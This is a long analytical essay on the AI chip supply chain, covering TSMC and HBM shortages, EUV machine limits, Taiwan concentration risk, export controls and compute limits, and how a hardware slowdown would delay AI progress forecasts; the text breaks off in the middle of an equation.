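The main AI chip families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, all moved to TSMC's N3 node at about the same time. They now compete for capacity that TSMC had built mainly for phones and PCs. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. TSMC couldn't install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom, the space with filtered air in which a fab operates.

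TSMC could move some wafers from phone chips to AI chips, but not enough to end the shortage. Phone companies were due to take about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those, about 109,000, went to AI chips instead, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. The industry often measures AI chips by the electrical power of the data centres they fill. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin computing needs 55,000 N3 wafers, so the diverted wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts. Patel expected American companies to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, so even this extreme case would add only a tenth to that. The extra chips would also need memory and packaging.

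Memory is also in short supply. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times in its newest generation, HBM4, so making more HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory by several times as many bits. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory saved would equal, in bits, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But because HBM needs more wafer area, the same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet 20–27% of demand, and manufacturers would first have to convert production lines.

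How much consumers will give up is uncertain. Chiam and colleagues expected sales of consumer devices to fall by 10–15%. In the same month, Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that smartphone sales might drop from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, a fall of 27%. The estimates cover different products, but such a wide gap within one firm suggests that both are rough. Rising prices have made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers have less reason to switch to HBM. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, SK Hynix and Micron have said that the memory shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030.

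Rental prices are independent evidence that chips are scarce. Patel estimates that owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. Owners charged about $2 an hour in 2024, and by 2026 some AI companies had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two to three years. The price should have fallen over that time, because newer chips do far more computing per dollar.

### How long factories and data centres take

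A new fab takes two to three years to build. Patel says many data centres take less than a year, and that Amazon has finished some in eight months. The largest take longer, and Epoch AI estimates about two years for a gigawatt. Data-centre developers can therefore respond to unexpected demand within a year or two, but in that time chip makers are limited to the fabs they have already started.

Google ran short of chip supply in late 2025. According to Patel, who pieced together his account from data on wafer orders and data centres, Google sold about a million TPUs to Anthropic, then saw demand for its own AI products surge and asked TSMC for more wafers. TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. Nvidia had committed to large orders earlier and got most of the supply.

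The delay is longer for memory, because manufacturers waited for prices to rise before they started building. Patel says his firm saw the coming demand in 2024, when AI models began to handle longer texts and so needed more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this. Manufacturers needed another three to six months to start on new fabs, which take two years to build. The total delay is 3.25 to 3.5 years, so the new fabs won't add much before late 2027 or 2028.

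### A ceiling set by EUV machines

New fabs will also need ASML's EUV machines. Patel expects the supply of these machines to become the tightest limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029, and in March 2026 he calculated how much computing power it would allow.

He started with the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin computing. It needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of the finest layers:

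55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million exposures

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies an average of five exposures for each of them. Patel assumed that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which he rounded up to 3.5. He put the number of machines already installed at 250 to 300 and expected ASML to make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, so

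700 machines / 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would be 52 gigawatts a year, about a quarter of the ceiling. But Patel expects Google and Anthropic to want similar amounts, and Elon Musk has talked about putting 100 gigawatts a year into space.

The calculation assumes that every EUV machine in the world is used to make AI chips. Patel said this won't happen, because making chips for phones and PCs requires EUV too. If half of the machines were used for AI chips, the limit would be 100 gigawatts.

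He also ignored improvements in the machines, to keep the calculation simple. This assumption matters most, because the ceiling is proportional to the number of wafers a machine exposes each hour. ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. At that rate, 700 machines could support about 635 gigawatts. But a fab can't reach the rated speed on every layer, because the rating assumes a standard dose of light and the finest patterns often need more. Many installed machines are also older and slower. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour may be about right for today's machines, but they will get faster.

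A third assumption is that a gigawatt of chips will always need 2 million exposures. Newer nodes tend to need more, but memory makers hope to stack DRAM cells in many layers by the end of the decade or soon after, as they already do with flash memory. Each exposure would then produce far more bits. Ordinary DRAM and HBM account for most of the exposures beyond the first 1.1 million, so this could raise the ceiling noticeably. The calculation also counts machines delivered during 2030 as if they had worked all year.

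Chip makers might also get around the limit by going back to 7-nanometre nodes, which don't require EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if buyers get desperate enough, but he expects such chips to perform badly. Less dense chips have less computing power, so developers have to spread a model over more of them, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one. As evidence, he says Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, although their peak speed is only two or three times as high. But both use closely related nodes, so the 20-fold gap must come mostly from design and networking. Engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7-nanometre chips too, as Patel accepts, but he doesn't accept that they could apply all of them.

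### How ASML's plans changed in seven months

Patel doubted that ASML could expand much faster. An EUV machine has four very complex main parts, whose supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, and a small number of highly specialised workers make Zeiss's mirrors. He thought that even with very aggressive expansion, ASML would make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade.

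Four months later, ASML announced plans to reach that level sooner. In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 EUV machines, not counting the High-NA models. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two years ahead of Patel's estimate. If ASML meant 30% of the 2026 figure both times, the 2028 total would be 104, which makes little difference.

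The announcement reassured investors at first. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose nearly 4%. But in October ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) adds that ASML is looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase it had considered for 2028, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. The chip makers also expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028, according to the interview with ASML's managers in *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (Earnings Whispers, 2026).

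The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is cutting the time to build and test an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If parts arrive on time, the same clean rooms could produce about 1.4 times as many machines (22 / 15.5), which more than covers the increase planned for 2027. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that, for the longer term, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

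ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. These are especially useful when cleanroom space is short, because a fab can produce more wafers without finding room for another machine. New machines are getting faster too. A model due in 2027 is rated at 260 wafers an hour, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects at least 330 at the start of the next decade, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*.

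The revised plans change Patel's ceiling as follows. Patel's own case uses his total of 700 machines, and the others start from 275 installed machines, the middle of his range. All cases assume that every machine is used for AI chips.

| Case | Machines in 2030 | Wafers an hour | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures, without rounding | 700 | 75 | 207 |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 75 | 223 |
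| ASML adds 30% every year until 2030 | 860 | 75 | 254 |
| ASML stays at 110 a year, and machines run a third faster | 755 | 100 | 298 |

Building more machines raises total chip-making capacity slowly, because the machines last for many years and by early 2026 ASML had already delivered or planned most of those that will be in use in 2030. Making the machines a third faster would add more capacity than two further years of 30% growth in ASML's output.

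Forecasts that treat chip supply as fixed are more reliable for 2027 than for 2030. The assumption is nearly right for 2027, because ASML is close to fully booked for that year and any fab that will open by then is already under construction. It is much weaker for 2030, because companies haven't yet made many of the decisions that will determine supply. Patel expected slow growth because the machines are hard to make and suppliers didn't believe in the demand, but within months suppliers began to take the demand more seriously.

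Plans can also be too high. At an investor day in 2022, ASML said it could build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but the figure for 2026 is about 65. Some of that gap may come from weak orders in the years between rather than trouble building machines. Still, the 110 machines for 2028 shouldn't be treated as certain. ASML is in a better position to reach that number than it was in 2022, because customers have already ordered many of the machines and it expects to ship over 50% more in 2026 than in 2025.

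### Why chip makers expand cautiously

Chip makers have often built factories during a boom and finished them in a slump. Memory makers lost money as recently as 2023, so they built almost no new factories in the years before the current shortage. Musk complained that companies such as Samsung, TSMC and Micron expand at a rate "much less than we would like", and his Terafab plan is partly a response to their caution.

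The growth rate makes it harder for companies to decide whether to build a fab. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5 times a year, it will grow 6 to 16 times in the two to three years it takes to build one. A company has to commit the money before most of the demand for the fab's chips exists. If the boom ends early, the company still has to pay for the building and the machines.

Suppose a new fab would earn $30 billion more than it cost if the boom lasted, and lose $30 billion if it didn't. The company should build it only if it thinks the boom has a better than even chance of lasting. If customers pay $15 billion in advance and can't get the money back, the possible loss falls to $15 billion, and the company should build if the chance is better than one in three:

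*p* × 30 > (1 − *p*) × 15, so *p* > 1/3

AI companies can afford to share this risk because they have more to gain from extra chips than the manufacturers do. By Patel's figures, the three or four EUV machines needed to make chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion. An AI company that can't get those chips loses the use of the whole data centre, which is a much larger loss than ASML's missed sales.

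Caution also compounds along the supply chain. Patel describes Nvidia planning for slightly less than AI companies ask for, and each supplier further down planning for less again. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and ASML's suppliers each planned for 90% of what their customers wanted, ASML's suppliers would prepare for only 66% of the original demand (0.9⁴).

This caution has started to ease. TSMC is investing record amounts, and ASML has agreed new prices with its main customers that better reflect what its machines are worth to them. The new prices will take full effect from 2028 and give ASML more reason to expand. But TSMC still prefers stable business. According to Patel, it would rather make Amazon's general-purpose processors than Amazon's AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the processors.

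### Can output keep growing 2.5 times a year?

EUV capacity could support the current growth in computing power until 2030 if AI gets a much larger share of it. Patel estimated that 20 gigawatts of new AI capacity would be added in 2026. At 2 million exposures per gigawatt, that would take 40 million exposures, roughly a quarter of the 163 million that about 275 machines can provide in a year at his rate. The table shows how fast the gigawatts added each year could grow between 2026 and 2030, and how much computing power per gigawatt would have to grow each year for total computing power to grow 2.5 times a year.

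| EUV supply in 2030 | AI's share | Gigawatts a year | Growth in gigawatts | Improvement needed per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | all | 207 | 1.79× a year | 1.39× a year |
| Patel's figures | half | 104 | 1.51× a year | 1.66× a year |
| ASML's plan, machines a third faster | all | 298 | 1.96× a year | 1.27× a year |
| ASML's plan, machines a third faster | half | 149 | 1.65× a year | 1.51× a year |

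By Dally's figures, Nvidia's chips have become about 1.8 times as energy-efficient each year, so all four cases are achievable if that pace continues. The starting point is uncertain, because the 20 gigawatts cover only the United States. If the world added 30 gigawatts in 2026, every figure in the last column would be about 11% higher, and in the hardest case chips would need to become 1.83 times as efficient each year, slightly faster than Nvidia's past pace. Much of Nvidia's past gain also came from shorter number formats, which designers can't shorten much further.

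The next two years may be harder than the table suggests, because cleanroom space and memory will run short before EUV machines do. At N3, AI chips will soon have little capacity left to take from other products. If their share of wafers rises from 60% to 86% in 2027, that alone will give them 1.4 times as many wafers, but taking the remaining 14% would multiply that by only 1.16. Any further growth at N3 will have to come from new fabs or better chips. Phone makers are moving to N2, where AI chips will compete with them again.

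Growth in AI computing power will probably slow in the early 2030s, because once AI uses most of the world's EUV capacity, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as that capacity. On ASML's current plans, the number of installed EUV machines rises about 25% a year until 2028. If that pace continued and computing power per exposure grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 a year, the computing power sold would grow by a factor of 1.75 to 2.25 a year. That would still be much faster than Moore's law, but four years of growth at 1.75 would yield about a quarter as much computing power as four years at 2.5. Faster EUV machines or further expansion by ASML would narrow the gap.

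The largest training runs will reach the supply limit before AI as a whole does. The computing power they use grows by a factor of 5 each year, twice the factor for computing power sold. If both trends continued from 2026 to 2030, the largest run would need 16 times as big a share of each year's new chips. Developers have some room to grow because, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch expects the growth in training compute to last until 2030. But developers also need chips to serve their customers, and in May 2026 Epoch found that demand for the text AI models produce was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer that wants a much larger training run will have to use chips that now serve customers or outbid other companies for new ones.

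## How easily could chip progress be interrupted?

Estimates of future chip supply assume that the factories keep running. Whether there are enough chip companies therefore also depends on whether progress would survive the loss of a plant, a supplier or a whole region. A writer who uses the name Gwern Branwen examined this in 2012 and has updated the essay since. *Slowing Moore’s Law* makes four claims:

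1. The pace of hardware affects which kinds of AI people build, and when.
2. A very small number of companies and plants make the world's advanced chips.
3. Those plants are fragile.
4. Governments could therefore slow Moore's law by regulating them.

Branwen asks only whether governments could do this. He doesn't argue that they should, and he points out that slower economic growth costs lives.

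### Which kind of AI comes first

Branwen infers that slower hardware would make whole brain emulation less likely to produce human-level machines before AI designed from scratch does. Emulation depends mostly on computing power, while designed AI might need much less of it if researchers found good enough algorithms. Which comes first would matter to people who consider emulations dangerous.

Neural networks have weakened this contrast. Engineers design them from scratch, but training them takes so much computing that a chip shortage would delay them too. Emulation is still much further off, so chip supply now affects when human-level AI arrives more than which kind arrives first.

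The second claim holds more strongly now than in 2012, when Branwen counted fewer than 14 companies behind most of the world's chips. Only three companies now make leading-edge chips, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly three-quarters of the foundry market. Branwen also expected the industry to stay concentrated under regulation, because chips from small plants would cost much more. Factory costs have risen since then, which supports his view.

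### A delay or a slower pace

An interruption can make hardware late once, or it can slow its growth. If computing per dollar doubles every *D* years, reaching a level *n* doublings away takes

*n* × *D* years normally, or *n* × *D* + *d* years after a single delay of *d* years

Suppose the doubling time *D* is two years. A one-year delay makes every later milestone a year late, whether it is three doublings away or ten. But if progress slows and the doubling time rises to three years, a milestone three doublings away comes three years late and one ten doublings away comes ten years late. A delay can shrink afterwards if engineers keep developing new products while the factories are shut.

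### A resin fire and a power dip

Moore's law had run for decades without a serious interruption, but Branwen doesn't take this as proof that it is robust. No major war had reached the main chip-making countries in that time, and governments had subsidised the industry instead of trying to stop it. He therefore looks at accidents for evidence of how easily progress could be interrupted.

On 4 July 1993 an explosion and fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan stopped production of a resin that most memory makers used to package their chips. The plant made 60% of the world's supply according to reports at the time, and more than 90% according to a later one. Speculators rushed to buy memory, and within about four weeks its average price for immediate delivery rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. Large computer companies had long-term contracts, and the price they paid rose less, from $37 in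 May to $55.

The industry found substitutes for the resin within a week, yet the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. Branwen cites a chart of memory prices, which stays flat from about 1993 to 1997, as evidence that the fire had a lasting effect. But Jim Handy, an analyst he quotes, says that a shortage was already developing before the fire and that other causes made it last so long. Memory prices had resumed their steep fall by the end of the 1990s, when a megabyte cost only about $1. The fire contributed to a delay, but there is no sign that it slowed the long-run trend.

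In December 2010, a voltage drop interrupted power for 0.07 seconds at a Japanese plant where Toshiba and SanDisk made flash memory. The drop was too large for the backup system to handle, and the plant needed two days to return to full operation. Toshiba warned that its shipments could fall by up to 20% over the next two months, equivalent to 7.5% of world supply.

Such a short interruption can reduce output this much because a wafer takes 8 to 12 weeks to process, and a power cut often ruins the wafers inside the machines. A fifth of two months' output is about 1.7 weeks of production, or 15–20% of the wafers in progress. *Slowing Moore's Law* treats the 20% as an actual loss, but Toshiba only forecast it, and one analyst called it a worst case. Even a 7.5% loss for two months is only 1.25% of a year's supply. A 13-minute outage in 2019 did more damage, reducing the world's flash output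 that quarter by about 16%, but both outages caused only short delays.

An accident at a chip plant costs buyers less if they can get chips elsewhere. In March 2000, lightning started a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico. Staff and sprinklers put it out in under ten minutes, but smoke contaminated much of the plant. The phone maker Nokia arranged to get chips elsewhere as soon as it understood how long the delay would be. Its rival Ericsson had no backup plan and lost about half a billion dollars. Today's AI chip designers would find it hard to switch manufacturers, because they have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before Samsung or Intel can make it.

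### Did the Thai floods bend the curve?

In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of an industry that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Shipments took until September 2012 to recover, and prices took longer. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid $0.04 a gigabyte just before the floods and as much as $0.06 afterwards. It didn't pay $0.04 again until September 2013, so the floods delayed cheaper storage by at least two years.

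Branwen expected the old trend to resume from the higher price. He relied on his version of Kryder's law, in which the price of storage halves every 12 months, and recorded four predictions.

| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

By the last date, a dollar bought less than half the storage he had predicted. Part of the error came from his starting assumption that costs were halving every year. Backblaze's costs fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, before the floods, which is a halving every 2.3 years. Between January 2015 and January 2017 they fell by 26%, a halving every 4.6 years. Progress did slow, but the halving time only doubled, whereas a comparison with Kryder's law would suggest that it grew almost fivefold.

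The floods alone can't easily explain slow progress in 2015, three years after shipments had recovered. Mergers may explain some of it. Seagate and Western Digital were both absorbing large acquisitions, which could have delayed new products and made it easier to keep prices high. But in Igami and Uetake's model of the industry, moderate changes in the number of companies had only a small effect on innovation.

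Weaker demand fits the timing better, because buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets and to laptops that store data in flash memory. Under Wright's law, costs fall half as fast if cumulative output grows half as fast, and Backblaze's figures show costs falling at half the old rate. Drive makers were also running out of ways to improve their existing recording method. Its replacement, which heats the disk with a laser, didn't sell in large numbers until the 2020s. The floods caused the delay, but weaker demand and technical limits probably caused most of the slowdown.

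Rising factory costs could slow chip progress even without an accident. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2011 model by Rupp and Selberherr in which a factory can't cost more than a fixed share of the world's yearly output. Once it reaches that share, its cost can grow only as fast as the world economy, and transistor counts grow more slowly too. With the share set at 0.03%, the model predicted a slowdown around 2025. World output is now a little over $110 trillion, so 0.03% is about $33 billion, which is what TSMC's 2-nanometre factory costs. The match is partly luck, since a share of 0.01% would have put the slowdown in 2015, and TSMC could afford to pay more for a factory.

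### How much depends on Taiwan

None of these accidents stopped the production of leading-edge processors, but a crisis over Taiwan could. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, based on factory capacity in 2024. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives an older figure of 92% for chips at 10 nanometres and below.

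Taiwan's share is higher than 92% for the newest AI chips. TSMC still makes all of its 3-nanometre (N3) and 2-nanometre (N2) wafers there, including those for Nvidia's Rubin. Samsung and Intel have comparable manufacturing processes but make few AI processors. Patel said in March 2026 that Nvidia was the only AI chip designer using Samsung, and only for one new product.

| Plants outside Taiwan | Most advanced process | Volume production |
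|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nanometres | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nanometres | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nanometres | 2028 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nanometres | Now |
| Intel, United States | 18A | Now |

The Arizona date comes from TSMC's October results call, which 张 (2026) transcribed in *台积电法说会*. The Kumamoto date comes from Focus Taiwan. TSMC has upgraded its plans for Japan. It originally intended the second Kumamoto fab to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

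One new fab wouldn't replace much. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin computing takes 55,000 N3 wafers, so a fab that made 20,000 a month would supply the processors for about 4.4 gigawatts a year. He expected American companies to add 20 gigawatts in 2026. The chips also need to be packaged, and in 2025 TSMC still had to send the first Blackwell wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging.

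TSMC is expanding quickly in the United States. In November it was about to start the fifth phase of its Arizona site and had pledged $265 billion, according to ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a further $100 billion investment on 4 December. But a fab takes two to three years to build, so one that TSMC starts now won't produce chips until about 2029.

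TSMC is expanding even more at home. Over the next few years it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, 张 reports. If they were all the same size, about 30% of the new capacity would be overseas. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that neither South Korea nor Arizona could match Taiwan's network of suppliers (Chen 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). The company's building plans suggest he believes this. The world will therefore depend on Taiwan somewhat less by 2030, but still heavily.

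### What a Taiwan crisis would cost

Published estimates of the economic loss vary by trillions of dollars.

| Source | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | $10.6 trillion (9.6% of world output) | about $5.9 trillion (5.3%) |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | $10 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | not estimated | $1.6 trillion |

The institute's figures appear on its site, Vision of Humanity. Rhodium Group's figure, cited by the Stimson Center, covers only the industries that use the chips. Rhodium calls its analysis conservative and partial because it leaves out knock-on effects, sanctions and military escalation.

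Bloomberg Economics gets a larger figure for a blockade partly because it includes the shortage's effects on the rest of the economy. It assumes that factories cut production in line with their chip supply, so a blockade reduces output of phones and other advanced electronics by 60%, and of cars and home electronics by 30%. It then adds the effects on trade and financial markets. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. If production stopped completely in every industry that needs chips, a war would cost more than 15% of world output. Bloomberg considers both a war and a blockade unlikely. For simplicity, it assumes that each lasts a year, though it thinks either would probably end sooner.

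Existing data centres would keep working, so the main loss for AI would be new computing power. Patel estimates that without Taiwan the world could add only 10 to 20 gigawatts a year, from Intel and Samsung, instead of the hundreds he otherwise expects by 2030. TSMC's American plants could add a few more. The world's AI computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave it at 38% (1 / 2.6) of the level it would otherwise have reached.

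The length of the delay would depend on whether the factories survived. If they survived a blockade, Bloomberg thinks exports could take months to restart, so AI hardware might be about a year late. Rebuilding destroyed factories would take much longer. If a war destroyed half of the world's roughly 275 EUV machines, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for 1.6 years, at the 85 machines a year it plans for 2027. Companies would also have to build the fabs. Patel adds that chip-making machines themselves contain chips from Taiwan. Evacuating TSMC's engineers would save their knowledge but not TSMC's production capacity.

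A war could also slow chip progress. It would probably remove the company that leads in transistor density, and Intel and Samsung would have to catch up before they could increase density further. Plants in South Korea and Japan might not help much at first, because fighting would disrupt shipping there too. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cut South Korea's output by 23% and Japan's by almost 15%.

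The chip industry has already come through a smaller shock. After the war with Iran began in 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies of oil, gas and industrial chemicals. Taiwan depends on imported energy, yet Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC raised its revenue forecast and warned only that the conflict could increase its costs. Chip making can evidently survive expensive inputs, but losing the plants would be far worse. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) uses the Hormuz closure to warn European governments to prepare for such a crisis.

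### Export controls

Concentration also makes the fourth claim plausible, because a government that wants to control advanced chips has to regulate only a few companies. The Dutch government, for example, keeps EUV machines out of China by controlling exports from one company, ASML. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times.

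Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips because ASML ships only dozens of huge EUV machines a year, whereas chip designers sell millions of small chips. ABC News reported that a Senate committee would question Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 3 December 2026 about how the company sold its chips abroad.

The controls have held back at least one strong competitor. The United States cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from TSMC. Patel thinks Huawei would otherwise probably have become TSMC's largest customer, and would arguably now be making better AI chips than Nvidia. Huawei's replacement manufacturer, SMIC, is still years behind TSMC.

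Critics reply that export controls speed up a separate Chinese industry, because Chinese chip designers who can't buy abroad have to support domestic suppliers. Patel expects China to make all the parts of its own older types of lithography machine by 2030, perhaps 100 machines a year, compared with the hundreds ASML sells now. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production.

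It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. China was already subsidising chip makers heavily in the early 2000s. Years before the current restrictions, the architect of China's Loongson processor forecast that Chinese chips would match Intel's by about 2031, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. China would have tried to catch up anyway, though probably less urgently and with more foreign machines.

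Controls can therefore delay China's progress at first and speed it up later. If they put China five years further behind but made it close the gap by half a year every year, the gap they created would be gone in ten years. That trade-off favours the United States if the most important advances in AI come soon. Patel thinks that if those advances take until 2035, China could catch up dramatically and perhaps produce more chips than the West.

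### Limits on training compute

A government could also regulate how developers use chips. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Some AI safety researchers want governments to go further and agree on a maximum amount of training compute. Such limits are workable only because large training runs need many specialised chips, and the few companies that make these chips could register them when they sell them.

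Around 2009, the writer Anthony Berglas proposed the more drastic step of banning the production of faster computers. He reasoned that a small team anywhere could write the software for AI, but only large organisations could make the chips. He compared chips to nuclear fuel, which is much harder to produce than the rest of a bomb. Branwen develops the comparison and concludes that governments can control the most advanced version of a technology more easily than older ones. Fabs would also be hard to hide because they need huge buildings and tens of megawatts of power. Berglas later stopped believing that restricting hardware could work.

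A fixed limit on training compute would restrict AI less as chips and algorithms improved. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At Rubin's 16-bit speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, it takes only about 800 chips, which are easier to hide. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the limit could match one that previously needed nine times as much compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold AI at the same level. Stopping the production of new chips would not remove the millions already in data centres.

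Political agreement on a limit would be harder to get than technical control. Branwen thought China very unlikely to join, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international agreements that it sees as serving the West. The United States now has reasons to refuse too, since it is a large shareholder in Intel and wants more chip factories at home. If the other chip-making countries agreed on a limit without China, they could enforce it on China only as long as China needed their machines.

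## What happens to AI forecasts if hardware progress slows

If chips stopped improving, AI would still advance for a while, because developers could buy more chips and find better methods. The delay to AI progress would depend on how fast chip purchases grow and methods improve, and on whether both can continue without better hardware.

### How long would a slowdown delay an advance?

Suppose a new ability needs *M* times as much effective compute as today's best models have. The time to reach it is

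years = ln *M* / (ln *h* + ln *s* + ln *a*)

where *h* is the yearly growth factor from faster chips, *s* the factor from using more chips and running them for longer, and *a* the factor from algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's breakdown of training compute gives 1.41 for *h* and 2.59 for *s*, and a common estimate of *a* is 3. If *M* is 1,000, then

6.91 / (0.34 + 0.95 + 1.10) = 2.9 years

Without faster chips, the wait rises to 3.4 years. If chips keep improving but developers stop using more of them and stop lengthening training runs, it rises to 4.8 years. With algorithmic progress alone, it rises to 6.3 years.

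The end of Moore's law would cause a shorter delay than the half-year that would come from losing all progress in chip speed. Better transistors multiply chip speed by only about 1.10 to 1.23 a year, according to the estimates based on Dally's figures. If that contribution disappeared and designers kept making their other improvements, the wait would be between 3.0 and 3.2 years, a delay of six weeks to a little over three months.

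### How fast do algorithms improve?

The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figure excludes post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Gundlach and colleagues got the same figure from prices in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms.

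*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that these two results agree closely with a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A wider set of estimates varies much more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho found error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, gives about 6 times a year.

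The most extreme estimates of algorithmic progress measure only part of it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports a gain of about 1.6 times a year, but it holds training data and model size fixed, so it excludes gains from better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. That figure is too high for forecasts of the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can save a great deal of compute by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level.

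| Years to 1,000 times the effective compute | *a* = 1.6 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps growing | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Chips stop getting faster | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| No more chips, no longer runs | 8.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Algorithms alone | 14.7 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

If Ho's best guess is right, a complete halt in chip speed improvements would delay the advance by only about ten weeks. But the formula keeps *a* constant whatever happens to hardware, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would be.

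Some methods give large gains only at large scale. Ho describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach's team, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but this is a very long extrapolation, since the team's largest runs used about 10¹⁸. If it is even roughly right, much of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from using a few good methods on ever larger runs, and that progress would have been much smaller if the runs had stopped growing.

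### Forecasts in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give another reason. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and his co-authors forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, from two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

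d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

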